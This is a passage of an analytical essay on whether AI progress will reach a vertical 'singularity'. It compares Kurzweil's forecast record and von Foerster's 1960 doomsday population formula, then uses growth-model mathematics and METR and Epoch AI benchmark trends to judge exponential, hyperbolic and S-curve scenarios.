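Kurzweil has been making predictions with specific dates since 1990, so his record is another way to compare fields. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 86 per cent of them correct, including some that came true a year or two late. The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the same predictions, and *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reported that they rated only about two fifths true or mostly true. When he repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, the figure fell to roughly a quarter.

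Much of the gap between Kurzweil's ratings of his predictions and the volunteers' ratings comes from how strictly they read them. When he had predicted that a device would be common, Kurzweil tended to count the prediction as correct if people could buy one, while the volunteers looked for common use. Both assessments give an overall accuracy rate rather than one for each field, but some of his clearer predictions can be sorted by subject.

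| Field | Prediction | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | A computer beats the world chess champion | By about 2000 | Happened in 1997 |
| Computing | $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2019 | Still about 50 times short in 2022 |
| Computing | People dictate most text instead of typing it | 2009 | Most people still typed |
| Transport | Cars drive themselves on major highways | 2009 | No such highways existed |
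| Medicine | Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | About 2011 | It rose by about two months a year in the US |
| Nanotechnology | Engineers build self-replicating machines at the nanometre scale | About 2026 | No such machine is in use |

Kurzweil's predictions about computing did better, though by less than one might expect. He was most accurate about what computers would be able to do. His forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 looks much more likely to come true than it once did. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations, although Kurzweil's own bet requires two-hour interviews. He was less accurate about prices and least accurate about what people would use. In 2005, for example, a reader commenting on Quiggin's essay complained that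 usable speech recognition was still nowhere near. Phones now recognise speech very well, yet most people still type.

Kurzweil's predictions about medicine and nanotechnology missed by much more. He expected the annual gain in life expectancy to reach one year, about six times what the US achieved. Six examples are too few to establish a success rate, but the failures fit the rest of the evidence. He did worst where progress depended on trials in living people or on machines that nobody knew how to build, and faster computers could not remove those obstacles.

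### Measurements that could decide it

Drug trials would be a more informative test of premise 4 than another proof in mathematics, which would add little because answers in that field are unusually easy to check. If AI can predict what drugs do in people, its drug candidates should pass phase II more often than the usual 40 per cent. A hundred candidates would be enough to distinguish a success rate of 60 per cent from the usual rate. A larger effect should appear in the number of approvals per billion dollars of research. That number would have to double within about a decade, and keep doubling, before progress in medicine even roughly resembled progress in computing.

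The best measure for software is the number of finished products that people use. If releases and downloads start to rise as fast as coding activity, companies are automating their bottlenecks. In robotics, the hours of practice a robot needs to learn a new task should keep falling.

Nordhaus (2021) published his data and code, so anyone can repeat his tests with newer figures. The tests would also detect a very fast takeoff early. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that Faster, Please! criticises, the economy grows by 50 per cent in 2032. In Nordhaus's model, capital's share of income would have to rise from less than half in 2025 to more than 80 per cent by then, and a shift of that size would appear in the quarterly accounts years beforehand.

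Full convergence also requires advances in other fields to improve computing in return, which the protein research did not show. The clearest evidence would be a new material or manufacturing method that came out of AI-assisted chemistry or robotics and made chips measurably cheaper.

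## What shape does the growth have?

Even if all four premises hold, progress could grow exponentially, approach infinity at a finite date, or follow an S-curve and eventually level off. These curves can look alike for a long time before they diverge widely. One famous forecast had growth reaching infinity in November 2026. That date has passed, so the entire forecast can now be compared with what happened.

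### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the S-curve that fruit flies follow in a milk bottle, where crowding slows their growth. People, they argued, can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might make survival easier. They therefore let growth per person rise with the number of people, N:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is a hyperbola with its vertical limit at the date t₀:

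N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

If k is 1, twice as many people add four times as many each year. Von Foerster, a cybernetics researcher at the University of Illinois, and his two co-authors fitted the three constants to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimates deviated from this curve by about 7 per cent. The limit had a margin of error of five and a half years, and the exact day was von Foerster's birthday, so the choice of day was at least partly a joke.

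They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Most of the improvement between Charlemagne and Elizabeth came from her being nearer to the date, since each of their errors is about a quarter of the time that was left.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Error of the formula |
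|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times the actual figure |
| 2025 | 96.3 | 8.2 | 12 times the actual figure |

For more than three decades, the formula underestimated population. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the limit. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the turning point at about 1993.

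The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than the total population did. It peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which comes to 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. Actual growth fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s, but the population was above the curve by then, so the total didn't fall below it for another 20 years.

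A plain exponential would have predicted the population in 2000 slightly better than the hyperbola. Population grew by about 1.9 per cent a year in the 1950s, and at that rate 3 billion people in 1960 become 6.4 billion in 2000. The hyperbola gives 6.9 billion, and the true figure was 6.2 billion. Forty years of totals would therefore have given little basis for choosing between the two curves, although the hyperbola fits the previous two thousand years far better than any single exponential.

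### A loop that broke at one link

Population growth slowed without people running out of food or room. They had fewer children as contraception became easier to get, more women had schooling and jobs, and families moved to cities. According to SciTechDaily, the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is the cut von Foerster and colleagues had recommended. They imagined a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat". Most of the fall came instead from families' own decisions, though some governments, notably China's, used force. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

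The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the forecast in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that he credits the hyperbola with beating conventional projections, which underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. He thinks the mistake was to treat one period's conditions as permanent. Someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic growth would have expected today's population by the year 1000. According to Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, he wants the same caution for AI forecasts, since the present pace may be real and important without leading to ever faster growth.

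Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replied that the 1960 paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected some limit to intervene. This is fair, since the paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before. But not all of the paper was a joke, since it also states "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace for at least three more generations.

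The case shows that a good fit over two thousand years doesn't guarantee the next fifty, and that growth can stop accelerating long before it meets a physical limit. It does not show that technology will follow population. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a feedback loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people, until richer parents stopped having more children. Machines partly made up for the missing workers, but they could not do research. If AI can, money can buy researchers directly, and the feedback loop could resume. A company that profits from a million AI researchers has no obvious reason to want fewer of them when it gets richer. Its growth is more likely to be limited by the cost of chips and electricity, or by ideas getting harder to find.

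### A hyperbola or a few steps?

Von Foerster's curve had no detailed economic theory behind it. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Suppose that every person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use every invention. Technology, A, then grows at a rate proportional to the population, L:

(dA/dt)/A = gL

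For most of history, better technology increased the population rather than average income. If population L is proportional to technology A, the two grow at the same rate, so dL/dt = gL². This is the 1960 equation with k equal to 1. Ord summarises Kremer's main finding as that, over the last million years, the growth rate of population was roughly proportional to its size.

Kremer also had evidence that didn't depend on fitting a curve. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World. By 1500, the larger the landmass, the denser its population and the more advanced its technology, and the people on Flinders Island had died out. The test is ingenious, but it has only five cases, and the regions differed in climate, crops and animals too. Kremer's full model allows for falling birth rates at high incomes, so it avoids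 the mistake in the 1960 formula.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied economic output instead of population and added random shocks, so that wars, plagues and lucky inventions could push the economy off its path. When he fitted the model to output since 10,000 BCE, its projected output typically became infinite around 2047. He read this as a sign that the system is unstable, not as a prediction that output will become infinite.

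The argument depends most on data from antiquity, which are the weakest. Nobody counted the world's population then. The 1960 formula gives 95 million for AD 1, while later estimates mostly range from about 170 to 300 million. There are no output figures for that time either, so economic historians largely estimate output by multiplying the estimated population by an assumed income close to subsistence. The long output series therefore mostly repeats the population series, and its agreement with a hyperbola is hardly independent evidence.

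Different periods of the same history also fit different curves. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Population grew exponentially at first, doubling about every 2,100 years. Growth then gradually sped up and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with a limit in 2030. The date of the limit is also uncertain, since a limit around 2100 with k at 1.17 also follows the historical data reasonably well in the interactive chart in *End of the world in 2026?*.

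In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different shape, a series of exponential phases, each faster than the last. The world economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years among hunters, every thousand years among farmers and every 15 years since industrialisation. Over a long enough period, such a series resembles a hyperbola, but the two differ in what they imply for the present. A hyperbola requires growth to speed up now, whereas in Hanson's account the growth rate stays constant until something starts a new phase. Hanson's account fits the last half century better. The world economy grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and has averaged closer to 3 per cent since 2000, even though it is several times larger. However, Hanson thought another phase was possible and that machine intelligence might start it, so his account gives little support to those who expect no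 singularity.

### Adding up the time to infinity

Ord asks in general which kinds of feedback lead to a vertical limit. Let A measure ability, and suppose that its growth depends only on its present level:

dA/dt = f(A)

To rise by a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). The sum of all these times, from the starting level A₀ upwards, is the time to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

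If the integral is finite, growth has a vertical limit at t*. If it isn't, A takes for ever to become infinite. (In both cases f must stay above zero, or growth stops.)

Economists usually assume that f is a power function, f(A) = kA^p. If p is above 1, A becomes infinite after a time of 1/(k(p − 1)A₀^(p−1)), where A₀ is its starting value, and if p is 1 or less, it never does. The 1960 population formula has a p of 2.01. In models of fully automated research with a fixed supply of chips, p is above 1 exactly when r, the returns to research, is above 1.

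If f(A) is a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches a vertical limit. Other formulas allow faster growth without one. With f(A) = A log A, growth per unit of A rises without bound, so A outruns every exponential. But the integral of 1/f(A) is infinite, so A has a finite value at every date, and its growth is double-exponential. Multiplying f(A) by log(log A) makes growth faster still without creating a limit, and more such factors can be added indefinitely. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 creates a vertical limit.

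Ord found afterwards that Kurzweil had favoured the same form. Kurzweil's 2005 version, given as W + W ln W in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, came from network effects, and Ord reasons similarly. If each of A researchers benefits slightly from having more colleagues, in proportion to log A, together they add A log A. Ord thinks this form holds only under narrow conditions, since even a small loss from duplicated work or from ideas becoming harder to find would eventually slow growth to below exponential.

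The table shows how long each kind of growth takes to multiply ability. All four start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate, 100 per cent per unit of time before compounding.

| f(A) | 1,000-fold | Millionfold | 10¹⁰⁰-fold | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exponential) | 6.9 | 13.8 | 230 | never |
| A + A ln A (Kurzweil) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.4 | never |
| A^1.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| A² | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1.0 | 1 |

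Kurzweil's curve never becomes infinite, but it reaches a millionfold increase in little more than a third of the time that A^1.1 needs. A^1.1 has a vertical limit, yet it doesn't catch up until both curves have passed about 10^9,565, a number with no conceivable physical meaning. Whether growth has a vertical limit is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will be at levels people could encounter.

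### Why the loops have to get shorter

These equations assume that every improvement feeds back at once, but real feedback comes in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the howl builds up in steps. The delay is too short for most listeners to notice. In AI, the time for one trip round the loop, called the generation time, can be months.

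Suppose each generation adds A² to ability, A, which in the continuous equation would produce a hyperbola. Starting from 2, ability rises to 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then about 10¹³. If every generation takes a year, ability grows very fast but is finite in every year.

Ord proves that growth in steps has a vertical asymptote only if it meets two conditions. The times the steps take must have a finite sum, so that infinitely many steps fit before some date. The gains must add up to infinity, which is a surprisingly weak condition because they can do so even while shrinking from one step to the next.

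In one of his examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. These times add up to infinity, so there is no vertical limit. In another, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is very slightly less, and adds only 1/n to ability. This process reaches a vertical limit after about 100 years. If both start with an ability of 1, each completes four rounds in about two years. By then the first has reached a number 620 digits long, and the second has reached about 3. Half a century later, the second is still only at about 70. The theorem correctly identifies which process reaches infinity in a finite time, but the first process is the greater concern for anyone worried about dangerous speed.

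It also changes how to read a shrinking doubling time. If a system grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points, its ability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is finite at every date, but a forecaster who knew only power laws would expect ability to become infinite at some date.

Generation times are unlikely to approach zero. According to Ord, AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving how companies train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains if the rest stayed the same.

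To see the effect of a minimum generation time, suppose first that there is none. The first generation takes 12 months, each one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and each makes the system 50 per cent better. The times add up to 120 months, so the trend predicts infinite ability at year ten. Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month. The system follows the predicted path for just over nine years, improving about 17,000-fold, and then grows exponentially at about 130-fold a year. If ability has a ceiling, growth eventually levels off, as in an S-curve. Ord thinks a sequence like this is plausible: exponential growth at human speed, a period of acceleration, exponential growth at machine speed, and then levelling off. The three disputed shapes could therefore all occur in the same history.

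### Straight on one scale, infinite on another

Ability has no natural unit, and the choice of unit can change the shape of its growth. Ord's example is the average time between failures, a measure engineers use. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes per 100 hours of work and its developers remove two of them every year.

| Year | Mistakes per 100 hours | Hours between mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
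| 1 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The middle column falls in a straight line, and the last follows a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote at year five. The only extraordinary change that year is that the system stops making mistakes at this kind of work. Ord calls the asymptote a coordinate singularity, a term from the physics of black holes, because it comes from the way people measure.

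Logarithms are more benign. They cannot hide a vertical limit, since the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. But they do turn an exponential into a straight line, as chess ratings do with the odds of winning. Changing to a logarithmic scale can therefore settle a dispute over whether progress is "exponential" or "linear" without adding any information about AI.

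### Two measures of the same models

METR's time horizon, one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress, here means the length of task that a model completes half the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses Ho and colleagues' method to combine many tests into one score. Equal increases in that score multiply a model's odds of solving a given problem by the same factor.

| Model | Date | Time horizon (50%) | Epoch index |
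|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Someone looking for a vertical limit could plot each figure at the middle of its period and draw a straight line through the two points, which would reach a doubling time of zero around the start of 2027.

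Drawing that line would be a mistake, because the periods overlap and the most recent one contains the fewest models. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates of the doubling time don't continue the decline. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for the version of METR's horizon that requires 80 per cent success, and Anthropic gives roughly four months. The simplest description of the growth is an exponential that became steeper around 2024.

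Epoch AI's index had the same bend. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the best score had risen 14 points a year over the previous two years, in nearly a straight line.

The horizon rises exponentially and the index linearly, yet the two measures agree well. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the horizon doubled almost six times while the index rose by 24 points, so one doubling corresponds to about 4 points. The index rises 14 points a year, so the horizon should double about every three and a half months, which is between METR's 89 days and the later readings. This rough check uses only two models, but it suggests that the growth curves differ in shape mostly because the measures use different scales.

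Growth toward a vertical limit steepens even on a logarithmic scale, so the index also allows a crude test for such a limit. On a hyperbolic path, the slope of the logarithm doubles each time the remaining time halves. If AI had been four years from a vertical limit in September 2024, the index would now be rising about twice as fast as it was then, and it isn't. If the limit had been 20 years away, the slope would have risen by only 11 per cent, too little to notice. The data are therefore evidence against a limit in the next few years, but they provide almost no evidence about a limit in the 2040s or an S-curve with a distant ceiling.

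Both measures are also nearing their limits. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, because few are long enough. If 4 points still equalled one doubling, Astra's score would imply a horizon of more than 60 hours, but that extrapolates beyond what METR's tasks can measure. The index depends on tests that strong models haven't yet mastered, and scores shift slightly when Epoch AI revises it. Even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR uses. As Ord points out, such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

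### Growth rates and generation times

Longer tasks would help most in the short run, but they are expensive. If the horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would pass 600 hours by the end of 2027. To measure a horizon that long, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person about 15 working weeks, and people would have to complete them to establish those times.

In the population forecast, the growth rate departed from the formula 20 years before the total did, which suggests watching the rate instead of the level. A steady rise of 14 points a year in the Epoch index until 2030 would fit an exponential. A vertical limit in 2044 would require a rise of about 20 points a year by 2030, and a lasting slowdown to well below 14 points a year would suggest an S-curve, provided that new and harder tests kept the scale comparable. Better archaeological and genetic evidence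 about ancient populations could help decide between Kremer's smooth acceleration and Hanson's steps.

No finite record could prove that a vertical limit lies ahead, because Ord's integral depends on f(A) at every level of ability, including those no system has reached. For the same reason, a few years of strong or weak returns can't establish whether an explosion will happen. Ord therefore suggests that AI companies report their generation times, both for training new models from scratch and for the reinforcement learning that follows. If those times fell from months to weeks and kept falling, acceleration could continue for a while even without larger gains per generation. If they settled at a minimum, ability could still grow very fast, but it could not reach a vertical limit.
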